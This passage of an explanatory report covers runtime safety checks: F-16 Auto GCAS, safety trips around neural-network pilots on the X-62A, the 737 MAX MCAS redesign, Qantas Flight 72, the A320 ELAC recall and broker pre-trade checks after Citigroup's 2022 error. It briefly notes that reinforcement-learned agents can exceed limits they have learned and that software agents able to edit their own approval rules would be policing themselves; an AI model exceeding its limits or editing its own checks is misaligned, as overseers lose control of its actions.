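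Warnings alone can't prevent many of these crashes. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that a cockpit voice called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", while the instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. The student could not respond, and Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

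### Predicting the recovery

The system repeatedly tests whether a recovery begun now would clear the ground. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an effort to build open-source versions for other aircraft, describes the main parts. Together with the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list, they give the following cycle:

1. A monitor computes the path the jet would follow if it rolled level and pulled up.
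2. The monitor looks up the height of the ground along that path in an onboard database and adds a safety buffer.
3. If the path clears the buffered ground, the pilot keeps control and the cycle repeats.
4. If it doesn't, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g.
5. The autopilot hands control back once the jet is on a course that clears the ground.

The system is a Simplex architecture with the pilot as the advanced controller. Like the black-box variant of Mehmood and colleagues, it checks an escape path at runtime, so it waits as long as it safely can before intervening. Uber's one-second delay, by contrast, applied whether or not the car could still stop afterwards.

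Suppose an F-16 is flying at 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive over flat ground, and needs one second to roll its wings level. It descends at 200 × sin 30°, or 100 m/s, so the roll costs 100 m of height. The pull-up then follows an arc. One of the five g's only offsets gravity, which leaves four to bend the path, and the radius is

R = v² / (4g) = 200² / (4 × 9.81), or about 1,020 m.

The aircraft loses R × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 m, of height as it levels out from 30 degrees along that arc. The recovery needs about 237 m in total, so the system must act at that height plus a margin.

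This example assumes constant speed, no wind, an unchanged dive angle during the roll and an instant 5 g. It also assumes a perfectly circular arc, but this makes little difference. With the F-16 pitch equation in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the aircraft loses 134 m of altitude in the pull-up instead of 137 m. A slow response matters more, because the aircraft loses about another 50 m for every half-second before the pull takes effect.

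The required height also varies greatly with dive angle and terrain. In a 60-degree dive, the same recovery needs about 683 m. If the ground ahead rises one metre in every ten, the 30-degree dive needs about 310 m above the ground directly below. A fixed minimum altitude would be too low for some dives and needlessly high for others, which is a good reason to compute the path and compare it with a terrain map.

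The F-16 needs only one recovery manoeuvre because its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb. Slower, less powerful aircraft may be unable to climb over a ridge but can turn away from it, so the FAA VAIL Project describes controllers for them with at least three options: a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. Hobbs and colleagues note that a popular approach when several manoeuvres are available is to wait until only one still works, and then use it. This lets a pilot in a valley keep flying towards a ridge the aircraft can't climb over, as long as there is room to turn.

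### Why avoiding a collision ranks last

Auto GCAS has three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. When they conflict, the higher-priority requirement takes precedence, even though this ranks the system's purpose, preventing collisions, last.

| Situation | Response | Deciding requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system can't verify which way up the jet is | Leave the pilot in control | Do no harm |
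| The jet is refuelling in the air, or flying too slowly to pull up safely | Leave the pilot in control | Do no harm |
| The jet is landing | Leave the pilot in control | Do not interfere |
| The pilot is diving, but a later recovery would still work | Wait | Do not interfere |
| None of these applies, and the recovery path is about to meet the buffered ground | Roll and pull up | Prevent collisions |

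The first row shows why doing no harm takes priority. If the navigation unit fails and the software treats an upright jet as upside down, the maneuver meant to roll the jet upright and pull up would instead roll it upside down and pull it into the ground. The jet therefore runs hardware and software tests on the components that Auto GCAS relies on, and the system stays off if one of them has failed. Auto GCAS fails open, so the pilot's commands go through when it can't complete its check.

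That choice accepts some missed hazards to avoid dangerous interventions, which makes sense when a trained pilot is usually flying the jet competently. The case for it is much weaker if the pilot is unconscious when a sensor fails, but the system can't perform a safe manoeuvre if it can't determine which way is up.

The second requirement addresses the risk that pilots will switch the system off. In a study during its development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up (an automatic pull-up with no collision imminent) would probably make pilots switch it off. The engineers therefore needed to know how late a recovery must start for pilots not to find it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They also rated the timing and their anxiety.

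From these results, the researchers defined a fly-up as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. In the 30-degree dive, the jet descends 150 m in that time, so the fly-up should begin between 237 m and about 387 m. Allowances for map errors, wind and a slow response have to fit into those 150 m. Pilots who fly very low can select a mode with smaller buffers, which reduces false fly-ups but gives less protection.

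Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off. Auto GCAS therefore falls between a hard block and a soft warning. The recovery goes ahead if the pilot does nothing, which is the right default because the pilot may be unconscious. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because they could turn it off and because its manoeuvre matched their training.

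### Saves, false fly-ups and crashes

The highest published count, from Lockheed Martin, is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated it in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An earlier article from the laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020.

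The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) instead reports 11 F-16s and 15 people. The article also describes three other pilots whose survival the Air Force's safety centre attributes to software. Adding them to the laboratory's 12 gives 15, so this is probably a broader count. Any count of saves also depends on judging whether the pilot would have recovered without help, which is easy for an unconscious student but harder for a distracted pilot who might have looked up in time.

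The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground in the more than eight years since its introduction. Such crashes had caused three-quarters of pilot deaths in the fleet. This record is stronger evidence than the count of saves because it doesn't depend on guessing what a pilot would have done. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, so a few would still happen by that estimate.

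According to Air Combat Command, 103 test flights before the system entered service produced 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. By the formula for failure-free tests, that bounds the failure rate at about 0.18% per fly-up, provided that the tests resembled real emergencies. The tests provide little evidence of how often false fly-ups happen in ordinary flying. The Air Force doesn't seem to have published that rate, which is a significant gap because the design gives up so much to avoid false fly-ups.

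Auto GCAS can't prevent every crash. Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reports that an F-16 crashed in a field after partially losing power. Auto GCAS protects aircraft that still work properly, and a loss of power may disable the components it needs. It also doesn't protect against collisions with other aircraft, for which the developers built a separate system with nine possible manoeuvres.

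Other crashes involved jets without the system. A test pilot, Major Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died in 2001 when their jet flew into the ground, 13 years before Auto GCAS entered service. A squadron commander told Air Force Reserve Command that an automatic fly-up could have saved them. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and the F-35 received it in 2019. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin adding it to two of its jets, and Israel plans to add it to its F-16s.

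### Learned controllers on the X-62A

Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, but its path calculation does not depend on who is flying. The Air Force's X-62A is a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. Neural-network agents began flying it in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In September 2023 they flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

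The agents had learned to fight in simulation, where they beat human pilots five times out of five. But Defense News (2024) reports that the early agents had not learned to follow safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) says the developers added structural limits before the live flights. Training rewarded the agents for doing the right thing and corrected them when they didn't, but agents trained this way can still exceed the limits they have learned.

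The aircraft therefore had fixed protections as well. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe them in a safety analysis of a proposed formation-flying test:

- The aircraft's own software confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which leaves room for a recovery.
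- If the aircraft crosses one of a set of limits, a *safety trip* turns off the experimental controller and restores normal F-16 controls.
- A safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

In the proposed test, a further filter inside these protections would correct the neural network's commands to prevent collisions. The aircraft would fly in daylight and clear weather, within a range of altitudes chosen to keep it away from the ground. This arrangement relies on the pilot much more than Auto GCAS does, because someone must still fly the aircraft after a safety trip restores normal controls.

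The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights or, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, during the earlier flights.

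These flights showed that a learned controller can fly a fighter in close combat practice under such protections, but not that it would be safe without them. DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began. Twenty-one flights without a takeover are still consistent with needing one on up to about 14% of flights. The published accounts also omit how often the automatic safety trips turned the AI off, and the results of the dogfights are classified.

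The test conditions were also fairly favourable. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on a simulator for training such agents, notes that the X-62A did not combine its AI with real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from simulation. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same software.

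### Blending commands instead of switching

In September 2024 the X-62A also tested a gentler kind of override. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until the last moment and then takes over completely. The system that Singletary and colleagues built, called Guardrails, gradually mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

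Here h is the smallest safety margin along the predicted backup path, and β sets how early the system starts to intervene. Far from a limit, h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. As h falls to 0, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes control. For example, when λ is 0.5, a pilot command of 3 g and a backup command of 1 g combine into a 2 g command to the jet.

A human pilot flew these tests, but the method would treat a neural network's commands the same way. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the jet within both limits.

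In another, the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The mathematical model used in the safety proof had predicted no overshoot. The overshoot was harmless at 4 g, since an F-16 can pull about 9 g, but the same error at the aircraft's structural limit would be more serious.

Blending seems to suit limits that a pilot or AI may approach often, such as the edge of a training area. Intervening earlier to prevent ground collisions could create the nuisance that the 1.5-second rule is meant to avoid, especially for pilots who fly low on purpose.

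### The ASTM standard and aircraft without pilots

The standards organisation ASTM International describes a Simplex-style arrangement in its standard F3269, for use around a complex function that developers can't fully verify. Developers must provide strong evidence that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function (the counterpart of the baseline controller) work, so that safety doesn't rest on the complex function. The first version, from 2017, applied to uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision broadened it to aircraft systems in general.

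Auto GCAS fits this pattern well, with the pilot in place of the complex function. The X-62A fits it less well, because its last recovery function is a safety pilot. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft, which will have no safety pilot on board.

Removing the pilot also changes what "do no harm" requires. When a sensor fails on a crewed F-16, Auto GCAS can switch itself off and leave a trained human in charge. On an uncrewed aircraft, switching off would leave the neural network flying unsupervised, perhaps using the same faulty sensor. The aircraft would need a recovery that works without that sensor, such as a climb based on separate instruments. Hobbs and colleagues warn that each added safety mechanism adds components that can fail, and advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

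## Airliner flight-control software: when sensors are compared and when comparison fails

Like an uncrewed fighter, an airliner must identify a faulty sensor before it can recover without that sensor. Airliner flight-control software is conventional code with no learned component, but accident investigators and regulators have documented its cross-checks in unusual detail, including several that failed.

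Many of these checks concern the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In still air, it is roughly the nose's angle above the horizon minus the angle of climb. An aircraft with its nose 5° up therefore has an angle of attack of about 2° when climbing at 3°, and about 15° when sinking at 10°.

A larger angle of attack gives a wing more lift up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls and lift drops. Lowering the nose corrects this, so some flight-control software does it automatically when sensor readings show a high angle. If the readings are wrong, the software pushes down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

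### MCAS: one sensor and repeated commands

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, they make the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, a pilot who knows about this can fly the aircraft perfectly well in those conditions, but that isn't enough for certification. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and the pilot is flying manually, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

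On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration spent more than 22 months on its review before it let the aircraft fly again. The summary it published, FAA (2020), describes how false data from one angle-of-attack sensor led to repeated commands:

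1. The sensor reported a high angle, and MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
2. The pilot pressed an electric trim switch to move the stabiliser back.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later the sensor still reported a high angle, so MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

Any press of the pilot's trim switch, however short, reset MCAS so that it could start again, even though repeated corrections were good evidence that it was acting wrongly. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If each command moves it 2 units and each press moves it back 1.5, it is 3 units out of place after six rounds. Eventually the crew can't hold the nose up with the elevator, the hinged surface behind the stabiliser that the control column moves.

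The aircraft already had a second sensor on the other side of the nose, and a cockpit message, "AOA DISAGREE", to warn pilots when the two readings differed. Boeing had intended the message to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. Jacobsen (2024), in *Jacobsen Testimony*, told a US Senate committee about seeing the Lion Air flight data as an FAA engineer. Jacobsen first suspected a software error, and was shocked to learn that Boeing had deliberately designed MCAS to use one sensor and that the FAA had certified it.

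The Lion Air sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Nobody noticed during the repair, and Indonesian investigators couldn't determine whether mechanics had properly carried out the post-installation test. As with the clinic scale left in pounds, the reading was wrong before it reached the software. But the plane had a second sensor, and comparing the two would have exposed the error.

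Ethiopia's investigators put more of the blame on the sensors. In a passage that AirInsight quotes from their final report, they attribute the crash to sensor failures caused by production defects and argue that MCAS would not have activated without those failures. That is true, but sensors do fail, and in the same passage the investigators call MCAS a "hidden threat" that some other cause could have exposed. The FAA seems right to require that a single failed sensor not activate the redesigned MCAS.

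After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. This interim measure depended on pilots recognising the problem among several misleading alerts. The second crash came four months later. In its review of the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Uber's test cars had failed in a similar way, because their software relied on a human supervisor to act in the last second before a collision.

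### The redesigned MCAS

The return-to-service changes address the faults separately:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | Acts on one | Compares both, and rejects the input if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Repetition | Can act again five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | Acts once, and not again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
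| Authority | Moves the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, wherever it already is | Stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft |
| Disagreement message | Works only with the optional display | Works on every aircraft |

Comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes, but the other limits matter if the comparison fails. If a shared fault made both sensors read 15° too high, they would agree and MCAS would act. But it would act only once, and it would stop while the pilots could still hold the nose up with the control column. The limit on authority is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the angle-of-attack readings.

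The 5.5° threshold is a compromise. A sensor that reads 5° too high still passes the comparison if the other is accurate. A tighter threshold would catch that error, but it would also switch MCAS off more often when both sensors were working but their readings differed slightly, for example because of uneven airflow around the nose.

Boeing also added a monitor that compares the stabiliser commands from the aircraft's two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous ones. The sensor comparison can't catch a chip failure inside a computer, because the sensors may agree while the computer sends the wrong command. Boeing and the FAA had identified this kind of failure, which they judged extremely unlikely, when they reviewed the whole system after the crashes.

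### Two sensors and three sensors

Suppose the left sensor reads 4° and the right one reads 22°. They differ by 18°, so the redesigned MCAS doesn't act. But the readings don't show whether the aircraft is flying normally with a faulty right sensor or approaching a stall with a faulty left one. In the second case, the comparison would switch MCAS off in the conditions it was built for.

That is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's behaviour in a stall with MCAS on and off, and found that it met the rules both ways. Two sensors are therefore enough for MCAS, because it can do nothing when they disagree, without having to identify which one is wrong.

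A function that has to keep working when its sensors disagree needs a way to choose between their readings. With three sensors reading 4°, 5° and 22°, software can use the middle value, 5°. The average would be worse, because the bad reading raises it to 10.3°. If two of the three readings are good, the middle value is one of them or lies between them, however bad the third is.

Voting can also protect a calculation. In the standard arrangement, three computer channels do the same calculation, and a voter rejects the answer of a channel that disagrees with the other two (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*).

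Voting among three sensors can give the wrong answer when two fail in the same way. If ice froze two of them at the same angle, they would outvote the correct third sensor. A different kind of measurement can expose this fault. If an aircraft is flying level with its nose 4° up, its angle of attack should be roughly 4°, so a reading of 22° is implausible. This estimate from pitch and flight path is less accurate than a working sensor in gusty air, but ice on the sensors doesn't affect it. It could also help identify which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong.

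Designers also have to decide how long a disagreement must last before the software treats it as a fault. Rejecting a sensor for the whole flight after one brief glitch may discard a sensor that still works, but accepting its readings again as soon as they look normal is risky if the glitches keep coming. In 2008, the Airbus A330's rule for handling brief glitches let a false reading through.

### Qantas Flight 72

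On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers. It had three air data inertial reference units, boxes that supply the flight-control computers with measurements such as the angle of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated what happened when one of them malfunctioned. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) and FlightGlobal, which reported the findings, give this sequence:

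| Time from the first false data | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | At 37,000 feet, one unit starts sending intermittent false values, or spikes, for all flight parameters |
| 2 minutes | The flight-control computers respond to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down |
| Nearly 5 minutes | The aircraft pitches down again, less severely |

The other two units were available throughout, and a plain middle-value vote would have ignored the spikes. The A330's computers instead had a filter for brief errors. When they detected a spike, they held the last good angle-of-attack value for 1.2 seconds, then went back to using current data.

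This works well for a single short spike, which is over before the hold ends. It fails if a second spike is present just as the hold ends. To see how, suppose the true angle is 2° and the faulty unit sends spikes of 50°:

| Time | Faulty unit's reading | Response of the flight-control computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 50° | Rejects the spike and holds 2° |
| 0.3 s | 2° | Still holds 2° |
| 1.2 s | 50° | The hold ends, and the second spike gets through |

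With the spike included, the angle of attack appeared dangerously high, and the computers' stall protection lowered the nose.

The failure required a second spike at exactly the wrong time. A spike 0.6 seconds after the first would have ended during the hold, and one 2 seconds after the first would have started a new hold. The ATSB described the flaw as a limitation that mattered only in a very specific situation, but still classed it as a significant safety issue.

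A rare coincidence becomes much more likely when a fault keeps recurring. As an invented example, suppose spikes last 0.2 seconds and arrive at random, on average ten seconds after the previous hold ends. A spike will then be present at the end of about 2% of holds. Over five minutes, there would be about 27 holds and around a 40% chance that at least one spike got through the filter. Testing the filter against one or a few spikes could therefore easily miss the problem.

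Counting rejected spikes would help. After the third, for example, the software could ignore that unit for the rest of the flight, much as some Simplex designs latch. Alternatively, the software could lower the nose only when two of the three units report a high angle. That would have prevented this dive, but the software would then miss a real stall if two units had failed and read too low.

The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The ATSB counted at least 110 injured passengers. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that 119 people were injured, presumably including crew, and that some of the injuries were serious.

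Airbus then redesigned the algorithm that processes the angle of attack and modified the reference units, according to *Single event upset*, a page from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity. The ATSB was confident that the redesign would prevent the same type of accident. Its confidence seems reasonable for this combination of spikes, which engineers could now reproduce and test.

MCAS failed because it did not compare sensor readings. The A330 had three units and a filter, but data from one faulty unit still reached the flight controls. Engineers assessing a cross-check therefore need to examine how it handles a bad reading over time, as well as how many sensors it uses.

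The stall protection responded as designed to the value it received. Designers could make it stay off when it can't verify its inputs, as Auto GCAS does, but the aircraft would then have no protection if a real stall followed.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet of altitude. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the NTSB's account, reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French accident investigators BEA, adds that the autopilot corrected the movement after about four or five seconds.

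The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Four weeks after the flight, Airbus told operators in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that one hardware version, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Airbus reported that older software on ELAC B was unaffected, as was all software on the other hardware version, ELAC E.

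Operators had to go back to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus estimated three hours of work per aircraft. Some aircraft could have the old software uploaded, while others needed replacement computers. European and US regulators made the change mandatory the same day.

The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* later reported that fewer than 100 of them still needed the work. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 were in a configuration that might need a change.

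Airbus developed version L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, according to a company document cited by AeroMorning.

#### How radiation can change a command

A high-energy particle from space can flip one bit (binary digit) in a computer's memory or processor, which engineers call a *single event upset*. In an eight-bit memory cell, the number 4 is stored as 00000100. If a particle flips the second digit from the left, the cell contains 01000100, which is 68. The hardware isn't damaged, and the program keeps running with the wrong number.

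Daniels, a software-safety engineer, describes several layers of defence against flipped bits. Error-correcting memory can repair many of them, but it doesn't protect the processor's registers and cache. When channels vote, the others can outvote one affected by an upset. Software can also store important values three times. In the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues kept two ordinary copies of each critical value and a third with every bit inverted. If one copy no longer matched the others, the software restored it from one of them.

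With these defences, one flipped bit shouldn't move an elevator. Daniels suspects that bit flips are fairly common at cruising altitude and that most aircraft software copes with them, so he is surprised that an update caused trouble so soon after its release.

#### What investigators have established

Investigators haven't publicly explained why the ELAC's internal checks didn't prevent the event. The NTSB reported that Airbus had identified a concern with the ELAC's software design, but called it only a possible contributing factor. EASA, the European regulator, was equally cautious about an ELAC malfunction in its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued in July 2026. The NTSB doesn't seem to have published a final report since.

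Daniels offers the most specific explanation, which he labels a guess. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels didn't cross-check, and that the software lacked sufficient protection for its data, such as storing three copies.

Airbus's list of affected aircraft partly fits this guess. It includes the newer A320neo family, but older aircraft only if they have upturned wingtips or certain settings for a function that reduces wing load. The fault may lie in something L104 does only on those aircraft, or it may exist on the other aircraft too but be dangerous only where the structure has less margin.

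Radiation's role is less certain than much of the coverage suggests. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that Airbus had warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data. But SIDC, which accepts radiation as the cause, dates a powerful solar flare to 11 November, almost two weeks after the flight, so that flare couldn't have caused the incident. Radiation could still have caused an upset, because cosmic rays can do so without a solar storm.

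BEA's notice says the pitch-down probably happened during an ELAC switchover, when one computer hands control to the other. It doesn't mention radiation. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot glitch during such switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. As far as published accounts show, no court has tested that claim yet.

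The two explanations are compatible, since an upset could have disabled one computer and the handover could then have moved the elevator. In that case, the internal checks may have detected the fault correctly, and the handover caused the harm. If the bad value instead went straight to the elevator, the checks missed it. An engineer would fix the first problem by making the handover smoother and the second by adding a comparison.

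There may be evidence to decide between them. The NTSB has the flight recorders, and its investigators watched Thales, the maker of the ELACs, examine the computers in France. Other components went to their manufacturers. Germany's accident investigators joined later, with the equipment maker Northrop Grumman LITEF as their adviser, which suggests that the inquiry isn't limited to the ELAC.

Going back to L103+ was a sensible response to this uncertainty because it required knowing only that the older version didn't share L104's weakness, not exactly how L104 had failed. The rollback also removed whatever protection against loss of control L104 had added. EASA's July directive lets operators install later Airbus-approved versions other than L104.

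## Securities trading: hard blocks and warnings a trader can dismiss

A wrong trade is harder to reverse than a wrong elevator command, which an autopilot can correct within seconds. Once an exchange matches a sell order with a buyer, the seller can usually recover the shares only by buying them back at the new price. Brokers therefore check orders before sending them. Neither of the two trading failures below involved a learned component, but regulators have published detailed accounts of both.

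A broker's pre-trade check is a post-check on a proposed order, and commit comes when the order reaches the market and others can accept it. Suppose a customer's software proposes to buy 500 shares at $40 each, for a total of $20,000. The broker's software might run three tests:

- **Size:** the customer may spend up to $100,000 per order, so the order passes.
- **Price:** the shares currently trade at $39.50, and the broker allows a difference of 5%, so the order passes.
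- **Exposure:** the customer already has $985,000 of orders outstanding and a limit of $1 million. This order would bring the total to $1,005,000, so the software rejects it.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made such checks compulsory with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why. Some brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's identity, without checking the orders first. Algorithms could already send more than 1,000 orders a second, too fast for anyone to stop a malfunction by hand.

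Under the rule, a broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders
- reject orders that break a rule that applies before trading, such as a trading halt, or that the customer may not place
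- let only approved people use the trading systems
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

The first three controls have to be automatic and act before an order reaches the market. The rule doesn't set the limits, because a broker serving small investors needs different limits from one serving high-speed traders. Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

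Price and size tests catch different mistakes. The SEC gives the example of an order for 2,000 shares at $2 that someone enters as 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value would miss the mistake, but a comparison with the market price would catch it.

The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, because it is legally responsible for all trading under its identity and bears the immediate financial risk. A customer who ran the checks would be "policing itself" and could raise its own limit whenever it got in the way. Software agents that can edit their own approval rules raise the same problem. Brokers may buy the software from an outside company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. The one exception is that a broker may delegate certain regulatory checks to a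 customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better, but the broker that provides the access must keep control of the financial limits.

Some firms wanted exchanges to run the checks instead of brokers. The SEC allows brokers to use an exchange's tools, but an exchange can't see a customer's trading on other exchanges. A broker could split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but couldn't move unused allowance between them. One exchange could then wrongly block the customer's orders while $800,000 of the limit was unused at the others.

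### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each described what happened next in a *Final Notice* (2024).

The order-entry system let traders specify a basket of shares by value or by number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion.

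| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket the trader intended | not given | $58 million |
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by that system at once | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
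| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and stopped any order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. The basket's orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so if the $444 billion had been spread evenly over the 349 stocks, every order would have been under the $2 billion limit.

The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket. A second hard block rejected orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it covered only orders sent directly to the market, not those sent through the algorithm. The FCA found that applying it to the algorithm's orders would have stopped all of them.

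Within two weeks Citigroup had added both blocks and cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million. But 349 orders just under the new limit would total about $87 billion, so the limit on the basket is still essential.

The algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sale over the day. It sold about $100 million a minute for 14 minutes, which left some time to cancel, as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions does. The trader noticed the mistake when a risk display showed a large and growing short position (a bet that prices will fall) instead of the opposite.

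Neither team monitoring trading had warned the trader. One team was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled.

Another safeguard suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the safeguard suspended only eight orders. The FCA says that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

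An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the company £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered four years of weaknesses in trading controls, which the regulator had repeatedly raised with the company.

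### 711 warnings in one window

The order-entry system warned the trader with 711 messages in a single pop-up window. According to the PRA, 65 of them reported hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so reading everything would have taken 40 screenfuls. It had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader could press the first without scrolling. Pressing it cancelled the 58 orders with hard blocks and let the other 291 continue.

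The most useful warning should have been the one about the total. Any basket over $100 million triggered it, but on that day it came at the bottom of the list and contained no figure, only the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". (The wave notional is the total value of the basket.)

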